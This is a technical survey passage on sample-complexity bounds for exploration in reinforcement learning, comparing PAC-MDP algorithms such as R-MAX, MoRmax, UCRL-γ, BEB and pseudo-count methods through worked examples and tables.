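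The agent also has to succeed in all eight states at once. If it had a 5% chance of failing in each, it would fail somewhere in 34% of runs, and it has to cut the chance to 0.64% per state to bring this down to 5%. This puts S inside the logarithm, and the bound is of the order of

$$\frac{SA}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{S}{\delta}$$

The result shows that Delayed Q-learning's dependence on the number of states is optimal, up to logarithmic factors. In the running example, the 2009 bound gives only about 10,600 mistakes, fewer than Kakade's bound, because the 2009 bound leaves out the horizon. With constants set to 1, it exceeds Kakade's only when ε is below about 0.018.

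The theorem also assumes that the algorithm's policy is deterministic at every step and that, between steps, it may change only in the state the agent has just visited. This formally excludes R-MAX, which recomputes its whole table at once. Strehl and colleagues expected the bound to hold without these assumptions, since neither seems to hurt an agent whose problems are unrelated. They left open whether the 1/ε³ in R-MAX's upper bound is unavoidable in some harder MDP.

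### A model does not have to cost S²

Delayed Q-learning's bound grows with S and R-MAX's with S². The extra factor of S comes, as it does for MBIE-EB, from using the same data to build the model and to compute the values. Szita and Szepesvári (2010), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds*, showed that the model itself is not the cause, even though it has S²A entries.

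MoRmax keeps collecting new data. After m trials of a state-action pair, the agent starts another batch of m, and its current value function doesn't depend on the outcomes of that batch. The new batch only has to estimate the average of that one function, so the required m grows with the logarithm of S. The published formula gives 3.0 × 10^10 trials for the running example and 6.4 × 10^10 for a million states. For R-MAX, going from the running example to a million states multiplies m by more than 60,000.

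When a batch is complete, the agent may replace the pair's old transition frequencies with the new ones. It does this only if changes elsewhere have noticeably lowered the pair's value since the last replacement and the new frequencies would not raise it again. Values therefore never rise, and each pair has at most about 13,500 replacements in the running example. Szita and Szepesvári found it strange that the agent throws away each old batch, and they left open whether the proof needs this.

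The paper gives a bound of SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁶), which later papers quote, but the published proof does not seem to support the exponents of ε and 1−γ. The paper states that the agent may visit badly modelled state-action pairs about 2m times for every replacement. With this count, the coin argument of the general theorem gives SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸), the same as for Delayed Q-learning. The paper instead uses a lemma, stated without proof, that allows only about 12mSAH² risky steps. That limit leaves out both the number of replacements and the 1/ε windows that an escape can take.

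The lemma fails in a simple world where the agent enters some state only by rare chance, whatever it does. Every step is then risky until the agent has entered that state m times, and for small ε this takes longer than the lemma allows. These steps need not be mistakes, so the theorem could still be true. The linear dependence on S does not rely on the lemma, because S appears in the rest of the argument only in the product SA and in a logarithm.

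### Mistakes made while waiting

Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, raised the lower bound to the order of

$$\frac{SA}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

and removed both assumptions about the algorithm. With constants set to 1, this is about six million mistakes in the running example.

The hard world has four kinds of state. The agent spends about 11 steps on average in a waiting state, then moves to a decision state. Every action there leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for one that reaches the good state with probability 0.66. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives none. After about nine steps in either state, the agent returns to the waiting state. Its choice matters only in the decision state, where a wrong action lowers the value by about 0.7.

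The advantage of the best action is 16ε(1−γ), so by the same bandit theorem as before, finding it takes on the order of 1/(ε²(1−γ)²) trials of each action. The third factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the waiting state. All actions have the same effect there, but under Kakade's definition, an agent that will choose badly at the decision state is already making a mistake while it waits. Each wrong choice therefore makes every step of the wait before it count as a mistake. The full proof is harder because an agent may plan to choose well if it leaves the waiting state now and badly if it leaves three steps later.

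### Where the general theorem overcounts

Lattimore and Hutter also proved an upper bound that matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors, for worlds in which each action has at most two possible next states and the agent knows which two. Their algorithm, which later papers call UCRL-γ, resembles MBIE but uses a separate confidence interval for each transition probability. The improvement comes mostly from the analysis, which avoids several loose steps in the general theorem and in its application to R-MAX.

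One source of loss is confidence intervals that are wider than necessary. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step in a state, but has a 5% chance per step of falling into another state where it gets no reward forever. With γ = 0.9, the first state has a value of 6.9, and estimating that value within 0.1 requires estimating the 5% within about 0.0023. With Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes the largest possible variance, this takes about 338,000 trials at 95% confidence. With Bernstein's inequality, it takes about 65,000, because the bound uses the actual variance, which is much smaller for a probability near 0 or 1. In worlds like this one, the saving grows to a factor of 1/(1−γ) as γ approaches 1.

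The simulation lemma also assumes that the model can be as wrong as possible on every step. With γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100, so the variance of the next state's value can reach 2,500. Over an effective horizon of 100 steps, these variances would sum to 250,000. But the variances along a run are limited by the variance of the run's total return, which also lies between 0 and 100. A 1982 result by Sobel bounds their discounted sum by 1/(γ²(1−γ)²), or about 10,200. The total estimation error is therefore much smaller than the worst case on each step suggests.

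The coin argument loosens the bound the most. The general theorem requires m trials of every pair and assumes that any escape could lose the agent all its value. In the running example, a pair that the agent reaches once in 200 windows of H steps still needs all its 64 million trials, which take 12.8 billion windows. But an agent that rarely reaches a state loses little by misjudging it. Lattimore and Hutter give each state a weight w, the expected discounted number of visits from the agent's current position under its current policy, and require about w times as many trials. They ignore states whose weight is below ε(1−γ)/(4S), since together these states can change the agent's value by at most ε/4.

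Among states of similar weight w, their rule allows a few to have less data than the others. None may have fewer than 2wm trials, at most two may have between 2wm and 6wm, at most six between 6wm and 14wm, and so on. If the agent breaks the rule, more than κ states have only about κwm trials each, and the next window of H steps will add at least κw/2 trials to them on average. The total number of such trials is at most of the order of SA·κwm. Dividing this total by κw/2 cancels both κ and w, so the number of these windows is of the order of SA·m, however rarely the agent reaches any particular state.

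The table compares the resulting factors, without logarithms.

| Factor | General theorem with R-MAX | Lattimore and Hutter, two next states |
|---|---|---|
| State-action pairs | SA | SA |
| Trials of each pair | S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) | w/(ε²(1−γ)²) |
| Windows per trial | 1/(ε(1−γ)) | 1/w |
| Steps per window | 1/(1−γ) | 1/(1−γ) |
| Product | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) |

The agent also has to follow one policy long enough for the analysis to apply, which the agent that walked back and forth between two ends failed to do. UCRL-γ solves this by having the agent keep its old policy for another H steps after it has enough new data to update its model. In the running example, the agent makes at most 1,440 updates, and the delays add up to about 130,000 steps, which is negligible here.

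Lattimore and Hutter believed that the restriction to two next states was probably unnecessary. They could convert any world into one that satisfies it by replacing each action with a tree of two-way branches, but this brings back a factor of S. The obstacle to a direct proof is that Bernstein's inequality requires a value function that does not depend on the data, and the optimistic value function depends weakly on them. MoRmax avoids this problem by using fresh data.

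These comparisons leave out logarithms, which are large. In the running example, the leading factor of the restricted bound is 2 × 10^6. Including the paper's constants and logarithms raises it to more than 6 × 10^14.

### Q-learning with confidence bonuses

UCRL-γ stores a model. Among model-free algorithms, Delayed Q-learning still had the best bound by 2019. *Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that Delayed Q-learning makes on the order of 1/ε³ mistakes in some worlds with a fixed number of states and actions, so no better proof could bring its bound down to 1/ε².

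Their algorithm is Q-learning with an exploration bonus. On the k-th trial of a pair, the agent moves its estimate a fraction (H+1)/(H+k) of the way towards the sum of the reward, the discounted value of the next state, and a bonus that shrinks roughly as 1/√k. This fraction gives recent samples more weight, which matters because old ones use next-state values that were still too high. In the running example the paper's H is about 154, so after 10,000 trials the newest sample counts about 150 times as much as in a plain average. The agent acts on the lowest estimate it has had for each pair.

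For γ above 1/2, the bound is of the order of SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁷). To remove the extra factors of 1/ε, Dong and colleagues sort the agent's losses by size, where a loss is the amount V*(s) − Q*(s,a) by which the chosen action falls short of the best one. Ignoring all factors except ε and the size of the loss, they show that losses above η happen at most about 1/η² times. A single future loss of size η makes the current step a mistake only if the probability of reaching it is at least about ε/η. Each loss can therefore account for about η/ε windows, which gives at most about (1/η²)(η/ε) = 1/(ηε) windows in all. Losses far below ε cannot add up to ε within the horizon, so only values of η of the order of ε or larger matter, and the total is of the order of 1/ε².

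The general theorem instead combines two worst cases that do not occur together. It requires on the order of 1/ε² trials of a state-action pair, which an agent needs only to detect small losses. It also assumes that each trial may be so rare that the pair would matter only if the loss there were large.

The constants are again far from practical. With the bonus the proof requires, the estimate for an action that gives no reward stays at 10 or above until the action's bonus drops below 1. In the running example, that takes about 19 million trials.

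### Counting errors by their size

Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the exponent of 1/(1−γ) from 7 to 5.5, and to 3 when ε is small enough. Their proof uses the fact that the agent's value estimate exceeds the true value of its greedy policy by the expected discounted sum of the Bellman residuals that policy will encounter. On any step where the estimate is more than ε too high, that sum must therefore exceed ε.

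Residuals below ε/(8H), about 0.0002 in the running example, cannot add up to more than ε/8 over H steps, so the analysis sets them to zero. Zhang and colleagues call the total of the remaining residuals over the whole run the clipped pseudo-regret. They show that the number of mistakes is at most on the order of H/ε times this total, plus a smaller term. The analysis of Delayed Q-learning counts every residual above the margin as one escape, whatever its size, but in the clipped pseudo-regret a residual of 0.01 counts a hundredth as much as a residual of 1.

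Their first algorithm, UCB-Multistage, divides the trials of each pair into stages and updates the estimate at the end of a stage, using only the samples from that stage. Long stages give precise averages, but of next-state values that are out of date by the time the stage ends. The agent therefore runs long and short stages side by side, with B short stages for every long one. Leaving out logarithms, out-of-date values contribute SAH⁵/(εB) to the clipped pseudo-regret, and the bonuses for noisy averages contribute SABH⁴/ε. The two are equal at B = √H, where each is SAH^4.5/ε. Multiplying by H/ε gives a bound of

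$$\frac{SA}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^{5.5}}$$

which holds for every ε up to 1/(1−γ).

The second algorithm, UCB-Multistage-Advantage, makes the averages less noisy. The agent first learns a rough reference for the optimal values, then estimates only the differences from it. If the reference is within 0.1 of the truth, those differences have a variance of at most 0.01, while values between 0 and 10 can have a variance of up to 25. The lower noise allows the short stages to be much shorter, and the exponent falls to 3, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm needs memory proportional to SA and a constant amount of computation per step.

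Learning the reference adds a number of mistakes that does not depend on ε, so this number becomes negligible only when ε is small. The theorem requires ε to be below the inverse of some polynomial in S, A and 1/(1−γ), but it does not specify the polynomial. It therefore may not apply to a margin such as the running example's 0.1.

### The bounds side by side

The last column gives the leading factor for the running example, without constants and logarithms. Zhang and colleagues also list Median-PAC (Pazis, Parr and How, 2016), whose memory and computation per step grow with 1/ε².

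| Algorithm or result | Year | Order of the bound | Restrictions | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed Q-learning | 2006 | SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) | None | 2 × 10^13 |
| R-MAX | 2009 | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) | None | 2 × 10^11 |
| MoRmax | 2010 | SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁶) | Published proof appears incomplete | 2 × 10^9 |
| UCRL-γ | 2012 | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | Two known next states per pair | 2 × 10^6 |
| UCRL-γ, general worlds | 2012 | S²A/(ε²(1−γ)³) | None | 2 × 10^7 |
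| Median-PAC | 2016 | S²A/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) | Heavy memory and computation | 2 × 10^8 |
| Q-learning with bonuses | 2019 | SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁷) | γ above 1/2 | 2 × 10^10 |
| UCB-Multistage | 2020 | SA/(ε²(1−γ)^5.5) | None | 6 × 10^8 |
| UCB-Multistage-Advantage | 2020 | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | Very small ε | 2 × 10^6 |
| Lower bound, Kakade | 2003 | SA/(ε(1−γ)²) | None | 2 × 10^4 |
| Lower bound, Strehl and colleagues | 2009 | SA/ε² | Two assumptions about the algorithm | 2 × 10^3 |
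| Lower bound, Lattimore and Hutter | 2012 | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | None | 2 × 10^6 |

Zhang and colleagues write that UCB-Multistage beats all earlier algorithms, but this depends on the number of states. Its bound has an extra factor of 1/(1−γ)^2.5, while the general bound for UCRL-γ, from 2012, has an extra factor of S. For γ = 0.9, the first factor is about 316, so the UCRL-γ bound has the smaller leading factor when there are fewer than about 316 states. The bound for UCB-Multistage-Advantage has neither extra factor once ε is small enough.

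Agents with a simulator also need on the order of SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) samples to find a near-optimal policy. So for small ε, an agent that cannot choose which state to try next makes no more mistakes, up to logarithmic factors, than the number of samples an agent with a simulator needs. It may take far more steps in total, because the steps on which it acts well while reaching an unfamiliar state do not count as mistakes.

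*A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL as an Application* (2025) studies this neighbouring problem for agents that estimate a model and then plan as though it were exact. It lowers the known upper bound on the number of samples these agents need when δ is very small. For tasks of fixed length whose transition probabilities may change from step to step, it also proves that the new bound is the best possible for such δ. These results concern samples rather than mistakes, so they do not tighten any bound in the table.

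## From 2004 to today: thresholds and bonuses in experiments

The bounds so far cover every MDP of a given size. Experimenters instead run an agent in one MDP, usually a small one that makes exploration hard, and add up its reward. Strehl and Littman used two such MDPs in 2004. RiverSwim is a row of six states. Swimming left always works, and gives a reward of 5 at the left end. Swimming right, against the current, usually leaves the agent where it is, but the right end gives a reward of 10,000. SixArms has a starting state with six actions, or arms, and each arm sometimes takes the agent to a different room. The rooms with the largest rewards are reached by the arms that work least often. An agent that learned a model but explored by taking occasional random actions learned slowly in both MDPs.

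In 2008 Strehl and Littman returned to these worlds and ran E3, R-MAX, MBIE and MBIE-EB for 5,000 steps each. In RiverSwim all four found the large reward. In SixArms the two MBIE agents quickly ruled out the poor arms, but no value of m worked well for E3 or R-MAX. With a low m they settled on a poor arm too early, and with a high m they wasted trials on arms that were clearly worse.

In 2006, Strehl and colleagues tested their RTDP variants in a similar world with seven states and six actions. From the starting state, action j leads to room j with probability 1/j and otherwise does nothing. In room j, one action gives a reward of 1.5^j, and every action returns the agent to the start. Action 6 is best, earning an average of 1.63 per step (11.4 every seven steps), compared with 0.75 for action 1. The table gives the number of steps each agent needed to collect a total reward of 15,000, averaged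 over 500 runs, and the number of Bellman backups it computed. In the small-model version, R-MAX and RTDP-RMAX used m samples per state-action pair, and the other two agents used three. In the large-model version, all four could use up to 100.

| Agent | Setting, small model | Steps | Backups | Setting, large model | Steps | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-MAX | m = 6 | 12,129 | 8,761 | m = 9 | 11,286 | 336,384 |
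| MBIE | β = 0.7 | 12,914 | 4,406 | β = 0.05 | 10,135 | 603,513 |
| RTDP-IE | β = 0.9 | 13,075 | 5,558 | β = 0.2 | 11,042 | 4,391 |
| RTDP-RMAX | m = 4 | 13,118 | 5,618 | m = 1 | 11,127 | 4,438 |

An agent that knew the world from the start needed 9,213 steps, and one that acted at random needed 90,252. All four learners came within 43% of the best possible time. MBIE with the large model was the fastest, but RTDP-IE took only 9% more steps and computed less than a hundredth as many backups. These results give little support to Strehl and Littman's 2008 claim that MBIE greatly outperforms the RTDP variants in practice.

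The 2006 paper also includes a test on random MDPs with 50 states, five actions and at most five possible next states per action. R-MAX and MBIE earned slightly more per step than the RTDP variants but again needed far more computation. The curves for R-MAX and MBIE were so similar that the paper plots only one of them. Strehl and colleagues had to adjust the rewards because, when they drew them uniformly at random, the best policy almost always took the highest immediate reward, so the agent had no need to plan.

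### What tuning does to the guarantee

The R-MAX agent in the table used m = 6. For a world of that size, with the running example's γ, ε and δ and rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the formula from the R-MAX proof gives an m of about 55 million. Solving the same formula for ε with m = 6 guarantees only that the agent comes within about 300 of the optimal value. That guarantee is vacuous, because no value in such a world exceeds 10.

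This agent has a 33% chance of failing all six of its attempts at action 6. It then estimates that action 6 never works, so it never tries it again and keeps making mistakes forever. A PAC-MDP guarantee with δ = 0.05 allows at most 5% of runs to go wrong. Seventeen trials would reduce the chance of this failure to below 5%, but the agent would also have to try every other action 17 times. The setting m = 6 still gave the best score because the score is an average, and a run that misses action 6 may find action 5, which earns 1.27 per step.

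The 2008 settings are just as far from the values the proofs require. In RiverSwim, the best m for R-MAX was 16, while the formula gives about 730 million for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The best bonus constant for MBIE-EB was 0.4 times the largest reward, while the proof requires about 73 times. The best setting for MBIE reduced the confidence interval for transitions to zero width, so the agent treated its estimated probabilities as exact. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP*, points out that agents tuned in this way are no longer PAC-MDP. The practice continues in *ReversedQ* (2026), where the halved starting values also remove a margin that the regret proof needs.

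Results like these can't confirm or refute the theorem. A good score in one world is compatible with any worst-case bound, and the theorem doesn't cover an agent with m = 6. To contradict it, an agent with the prescribed m would have to exceed the bound in more than a fraction δ of runs. For R-MAX in the running example, each of those runs would need more than 3.5 × 10^13 mistakes, which would take over a year at a million steps per second. Most experiments also measure reward, which tells us little about the number of mistakes. Experiments can still show how loose a bound is in a particular world, and whether algorithms with nearly the same bound behave differently, as R-MAX and MBIE do in SixArms.

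### Using the first trials

R-MAX's main weakness in practice is that it ignores everything it sees before a pair's m-th trial. The agent of Rao and Whiteson (2012), in *V-MAX*, assumes only that the trials still to come will go as well as possible. After n of the m trials, its estimate is

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{n}{m}\Big(\hat R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big) + \Big(1-\frac{n}{m}\Big)V_{\max}$$

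Suppose a state has two actions, one that always gives a reward of 0 and one that always gives 1, with γ = 0.9 and m = 100. One trial of the zero-reward action lowers its estimate to 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.99. The other action's estimate stays at 10, so the agent never takes the zero-reward action again, whereas an R-MAX agent may take it 99 more times.

V-MAX has the same bound on mistakes as R-MAX. Its estimates can only fall as data arrive, and they match R-MAX's once every state-action pair has m trials. Before that they are at least as high, so the agent stays optimistic whenever the final model is accurate. Rao and Whiteson present this as the first use of early data that doesn't weaken the bound, although MBIE's bound is worse than R-MAX's only by logarithmic factors.

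The SixArms experiment compared four agents over 25,000 steps, because none of them learned the optimal policy in much shorter runs. V-MAX collected about as much reward as MBIE and far more than R-MAX. MBIE earned more early on, but only V-MAX consistently reached the highest possible reward per step.

MoRmax did worst, despite having the best published bound of the four. Suppose an arm succeeds one time in a hundred and m = 300. A batch of 300 trials has about a 5% chance of containing no successes. R-MAX faces this risk once per arm, but MoRmax faces it again with every new batch, so after ten batches the chance of at least one with no successes is about 40%. MoRmax therefore needs a larger m, and so explores more at the start.

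Rao and Whiteson designed a second world, Anchor, to mislead MBIE. In its first three states, three of the four actions give moderate rewards, while the fourth gives no reward but has a small chance of leading to a state where the agent can collect 100 per step. V-MAX clearly beat MBIE, which spent longer on the moderate rewards.

V-MAX's score also hardly changed with m once m was large enough, so Rao and Whiteson conclude that it needs little tuning. This probably depends on the worlds they chose. Both contain an action that gives the maximum reward on every step. The estimate for such an action stays at Vmax whatever m is, so an agent that finds one keeps taking it. If the two actions in the one-state example gave 0.5 and 0.9 instead, V-MAX would take the worse one about 0.7m times before abandoning it, not many fewer than the m times R-MAX would take it. The scores also leave out the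 experience used for tuning. Rao and Whiteson's first search alone took 100 runs of 25,000 steps, or 2.5 million steps, for each setting of each algorithm.

### The Bayesian challenge

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior over possible worlds, updates it as data arrive, and maximises its expected reward under these beliefs. Because its beliefs affect what it will do later, they become part of the state it plans over, and it explores only when the information is worth the reward it gives up. Strehl and colleagues set aside this optimal form of exploration, which is tractable only in special cases such as bandits.

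Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, approximate Bayes-optimal behavior with the Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB) algorithm. The agent plans with the average transition probabilities under its beliefs and adds a bonus of β/(1+n) to each reward, where n is the number of trials, counting the prior as imaginary trials. The bonus shrinks like 1/n because one more observation can change the average probabilities by at most 2/(1+n), summed over outcomes. For example, suppose the prior is worth one success and one failure, and the agent has reached the ridge in 5 of 10 attempts. Its estimate is 6/12. Another success makes it 7/13, a total change of 0.077 across the two outcomes, within the limit of 2/13.

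Over a horizon of H steps, a bonus with β = 2H² is enough to cover everything the ideal Bayesian agent could gain by learning. The rest of the proof uses known pairs and escape events as usual. BEB comes within ε of the ideal Bayesian policy on all but about SAH⁶/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors, compared with S²AH⁶/ε³ for the PAC-MDP algorithms of the time. But the two bounds use different benchmarks. The Bayesian policy is the best one given the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong, so an agent that matches it may never find the best policy for the actual world.

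Kolter and Ng prove that if an agent's bonus after n trials of an action is at most β/n^p, for a constant β and some p above 1/2, then there is a world in which the agent acts suboptimally forever with probability at least 15%. Their example is a bandit with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing. The second always gives slightly less than 0.75, and the agent knows this. After n trials, the average reward from the first action typically differs from 0.75 by an amount of order 1/√n. The bonus shrinks faster than that, so eventually it is too small to make up for an unluckily low average.

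With β = 1 and p = 1, the proof needs 22 trials and a second action worth 0.703. In 16% of runs, the first 22 trials of the better action contain at most 14 successes, so its average is at most 0.636, or 0.682 with the bonus of 1/22. The agent then switches to the second action, if it hasn't already, and loses 0.047 per step forever, because it gets no more data about the better one and never returns to it.

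Kolter and Ng conclude that no bonus shrinking faster than 1/√n can be PAC-MDP, but their proof fixes β before it chooses the world. A PAC-MDP algorithm knows ε in advance and may use it to set β. Hoeffding's inequality limits the shortfall in the average to √(L/2n), where L is the logarithm of one over the allowed failure probability, and for any margin η

$$\sqrt{\frac{L}{2n}} \;\le\; \eta + \frac{L}{8\eta n}$$

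A bonus of L/(8ηn) keeps every estimate from falling more than η below the truth, and the optimism condition of the general theorem allows a small shortfall. In the bandit with p = 1, the loss per step is 3/(64β), so a larger β makes it harmless. The negative theorem rules out a β that doesn't depend on ε, such as BEB's 2H², but not the 1/n rate itself. Lee and Oh's algorithm also has a 1/n bonus and relies on a similar trade-off. In their experiments, it lost less reward and took less computing time than earlier algorithms.

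Kolter and Ng tested BEB on a chain of five states where each action had the opposite effect one time in five. BEB earned more reward than MBIE-EB when each used the best of many settings of β, which was 2.5 for both. The β that BEB's proof requires, 72 for this horizon, made the agent far too cautious. A strong but wrong prior also hurt performance, because it shrinks the bonus and supplies a bad model. Kolter and Ng warn that the chain is too small for a rigorous comparison.

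Asmuth, Li, Littman, Nouri and Wingate published BOSS in the same year, a Bayesian algorithm that does have a PAC-MDP guarantee. Whenever a state-action pair reaches a set number of trials, the agent draws several models at random from its beliefs. It merges them into one MDP where, in each state, it chooses both an action and which sampled model decides the outcome. The best policy in the merged MDP is worth at least as much as the best policy in any single sample, so the agent is optimistic if even one sample is favourable enough. For example, with the same prior as before and five successes in ten attempts to reach the ridge, half of all samples put the chance of success above 0.5, and at least one of five samples does so 97% of the time. The bound on mistakes depends on how quickly the agent's beliefs concentrate on the true world.

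### A lower target

Kawaguchi relaxes the target instead. For each state-action pair, he considers every model the agent could have after h more samples and picks the one closest to the truth. The best value achievable in these models is the h-reachable value, and an agent meets his criterion, PAC-RMDP(h), if it comes within ε of this value on all but a polynomial number of steps. If the agent has failed to reach the ridge ten times in a row and h = 2, the closest model it could reach has a 2/12 chance of success, which makes moving from the valley worth 6.0. The agent only has to achieve about 6.0 instead of 8.18. A second condition excludes useless learners by requiring that, for some polynomial h, the reachable value is within ε of the optimal one.

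Kawaguchi's algorithm plans as if the next h trials of every state-action pair would all lead to the most valuable state. With h = 8, five successes in ten trials are counted as 13 in 18, which raises the estimated success rate from 0.5 to 0.72, while 500 successes in 1,000 trials raise it only to 0.504. After n trials, this optimism shrinks like h/n, while the errors in the model shrink more slowly, like 1/√n. The agent therefore stops exploring deliberately long before its model is precise, but keeps improving the model from the data it happens to collect. If h grows roughly like √n, the algorithm becomes MBIE.

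The published bound for small h has three fewer factors of 1/(1−γ) than MBIE's, but this seems to come from two mistakes in the proof. The proof assumes that an error of τ in a pair's next-state probabilities changes values by at most τ/(1−γ). If one state gives a reward of 1 forever, and another does the same but has a 0.0005 chance per step of falling into a dead end, then τ = 0.001. With γ = 0.9, their values differ by 0.045, not 0.01, because the risk recurs on every step. The proof also counts each window of H steps as a single step. Correcting both mistakes gives a bound of the same order as MBIE's.

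The practical case for the criterion therefore rests on the experiments. On the five-state chain, Kawaguchi's algorithm collected more reward than MBIE, BEB and two others. He ran BEB with the β its proof requires, which is 43,808 when γ = 0.95, although no value there exceeds 20. MBIE did reasonably well only when he set ε above 20, which makes its guarantee meaningless.

Kawaguchi also tested a version for continuous states on two simulated tasks. In one, a car has to drive away from a hill to gain enough speed to climb it. In the other, the agent chooses daily treatments for HIV and has to learn both how the drugs affect the virus and how the immune system copes without them. The related PAC-MDP algorithm reached the car's goal several times but kept exploring unless ε was too large to be meaningful. An agent that acted at random one time in ten failed on both tasks. Kawaguchi's agent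 did well with small h, although he set δ to 0.9, which allows the guarantee to fail in up to nine runs out of ten.

### Counting images that never repeat

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network estimates action values from inputs such as the screen of a video game. The same screen may never appear twice, so nearly every count is 0 or 1, and a bonus of β/√n hardly distinguishes one screen from another. Bellemare and colleagues proposed pseudo-counts in 2016 as a substitute. They train a density model, which assigns a probability to each input based on those seen so far. Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018), in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, describe how it works for state-action pairs. Let ρ be the probability the model assigns to a pair, and ρ′ the probability it assigns after one more training step on the same pair. If these were ordinary frequencies,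 they would equal N/n and (N+1)/(n+1), where N is the pair's count and n the total. Solving for N gives

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

A pair seen 5 times in 100 steps has ρ = 0.05 and ρ′ = 6/101, and the formula returns 5. If the agent meets a new screen that resembles earlier ones, the model might assign it probability 0.02 before training on it and 0.0206 after. The screen's pseudo-count is then about 33, although the agent had never seen it before.

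The agent receives a bonus proportional to 1/√N̂, as in MBIE-EB. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things right before scoring any points, the 2016 agent reached 15 rooms in 50 million frames, compared with two rooms without the bonus.

Ali Taïga and colleagues studied how much of MBIE-EB's guarantee still holds when the agent groups states or uses a bonus of the wrong size. If the agent treats groups of similar states as single states, the guarantee holds with the number of groups in place of S, but the agent can only come as close to optimal as the grouping allows. If the bonus is √p times too large, the bound on mistakes grows by a factor of p. A bonus that is too small is much worse. With the running example's 20 pairs and m = 6.4 × 10^7, shrinking the bonus by 30% raises the bound on the failure probability from 0.05 to over 5,000, which guarantees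 nothing. The tuned constants in the experiments above are often at least 100 times smaller than required. Ali Taïga and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.05 for the constants in the 2008 experiments, but Strehl and Littman report 0.4 and 0.8.

Pseudo-counts systematically make the bonus too small. Suppose the density model treats ten states as interchangeable, and the agent has taken a given action in this group on 50 of its first 100 steps. The agent has tried the action about five times in each state, but each state's pseudo-count is 96, nearly twice the count for the whole group. The error grows without limit as the agent spends a larger share of its time in one group. Ali Taïga and colleagues derived a corrected count, which requires updating the density model twice per step.

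They also tested agents in a maze of nine rooms. An agent with true counts reached the goal in most settings. Another agent used pseudo-counts from a density model that treated all positions in a room alike. It sometimes failed completely, because its bonus encouraged it to change rooms but didn't help it find its way within one, so it needed frequent random actions. With those, it collected more reward than the agent with true counts in the first 10,000 steps, since it didn't try every action in every position.

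In 2020, Ali Taïga, Bellemare and others added several kinds of bonus, including pseudo-counts, to the same Atari agent and compared them with ordinary random exploration. The bonuses raised the score in *Montezuma's Revenge* but gave no meaningful gain across the games known to be hard to explore. Methods that did best in *Montezuma's Revenge* often did worse than random exploration in easy games. Letting the agents play five times as much didn't help in the hard games either. The researchers suggest that recent progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* came more from changes in the neural networks than from better exploration.

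Liu and Brunskill give one reason why random exploration is enough in some of these games. In *Pong*, the angle at which the ball leaves the paddle depends only on where it hits, so the agent can return any ball at any angle and undo the effect of an earlier shot. If we ignore the ball's speed and the walls, and assume a predictable opponent, the game is locally symmetric, like a maze. In contrast, they group *Montezuma's Revenge* with the combination lock.

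## What the mistake count leaves out, and the stronger guarantees since 2017

An agent can make very few mistakes in Kakade's sense and still earn far less than it could have. Suppose it starts in front of two doors. The left door leads to a room with a reward of 0.1 on every step, the right door to a room with a reward of 1 on every step, and neither room has an exit. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 0.9 and going right is worth 9. An agent that goes left makes one mistake. Once it is in the left room, the best value it can achieve is 1, and it achieves that, so the count stays at one even though the agent earns a tenth of what it would have earned in the right room.

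The usual reply is that no learner can do better without prior knowledge. If someone swapped the doors, the agent would have the same information on its first step, so any algorithm enters the poor room with probability at least one half in one of the two worlds. Strehl and Littman use an example of this kind to explain why Fiechter assumed resets. No algorithm could satisfy a criterion that kept penalizing the agent for its first choice. But this reply doesn't help a designer who knows something about the doors. Optimistic agents are also especially vulnerable to traps, because they give untested actions the highest value.

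The count also leaves out the size of each mistake. With ε = 0.1 and values up to 10, a thousand mistakes can produce a total shortfall anywhere from 100 to 10,000. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) gives medical treatment as a case where this matters, since a few severe complications are not the same as many minor side effects.

Losses under ε don't count as mistakes. Suppose a one-state world has two actions, with rewards of 0.995 and 1. Always taking the worse action is worth 9.95 instead of 10, so an agent can do this forever without making a mistake. After a million steps it has collected 5,000 less than it could have. An R-MAX agent would behave this way if the worse action happened to look better in its m trials, because it ignores all later data.

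Finally, the bound does not limit when the mistakes happen, and the agent gets no signal when it makes one.

### Average loss

Strehl and Littman's 2008 paper proposes a measure based on the rewards that the agent actually receives. In a run of n steps, the agent's loss at step t is V*(s_t) minus the discounted reward it collects from step t to the end of the run, and its average loss is the mean of these n numbers. An agent that acts optimally can still have a positive or negative loss because of luck. If an agent in the valley moves at once and reaches the ridge on its first attempt, it collects 9, against an optimal value of 8.18, so its loss is −0.82. If it needs three attempts, it collects 7.29 and its loss is 0.89.

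An algorithm is PAC-MDP in this sense if its average loss over some polynomial number of steps n is below ε with probability at least 1−δ. Strehl and Littman prove that a small mistake count is enough to guarantee this. Their proof splits each loss into a gap, V*(s_t) − V^A(c_t), and a remainder that depends on chance.

Suppose the agent makes at most C mistakes. The gap is at most 1/(1−γ) on those steps and at most ε on all others, so the average gap over n steps is at most ε + C/(n(1−γ)). This is at most 2ε once n reaches C/(ε(1−γ)).

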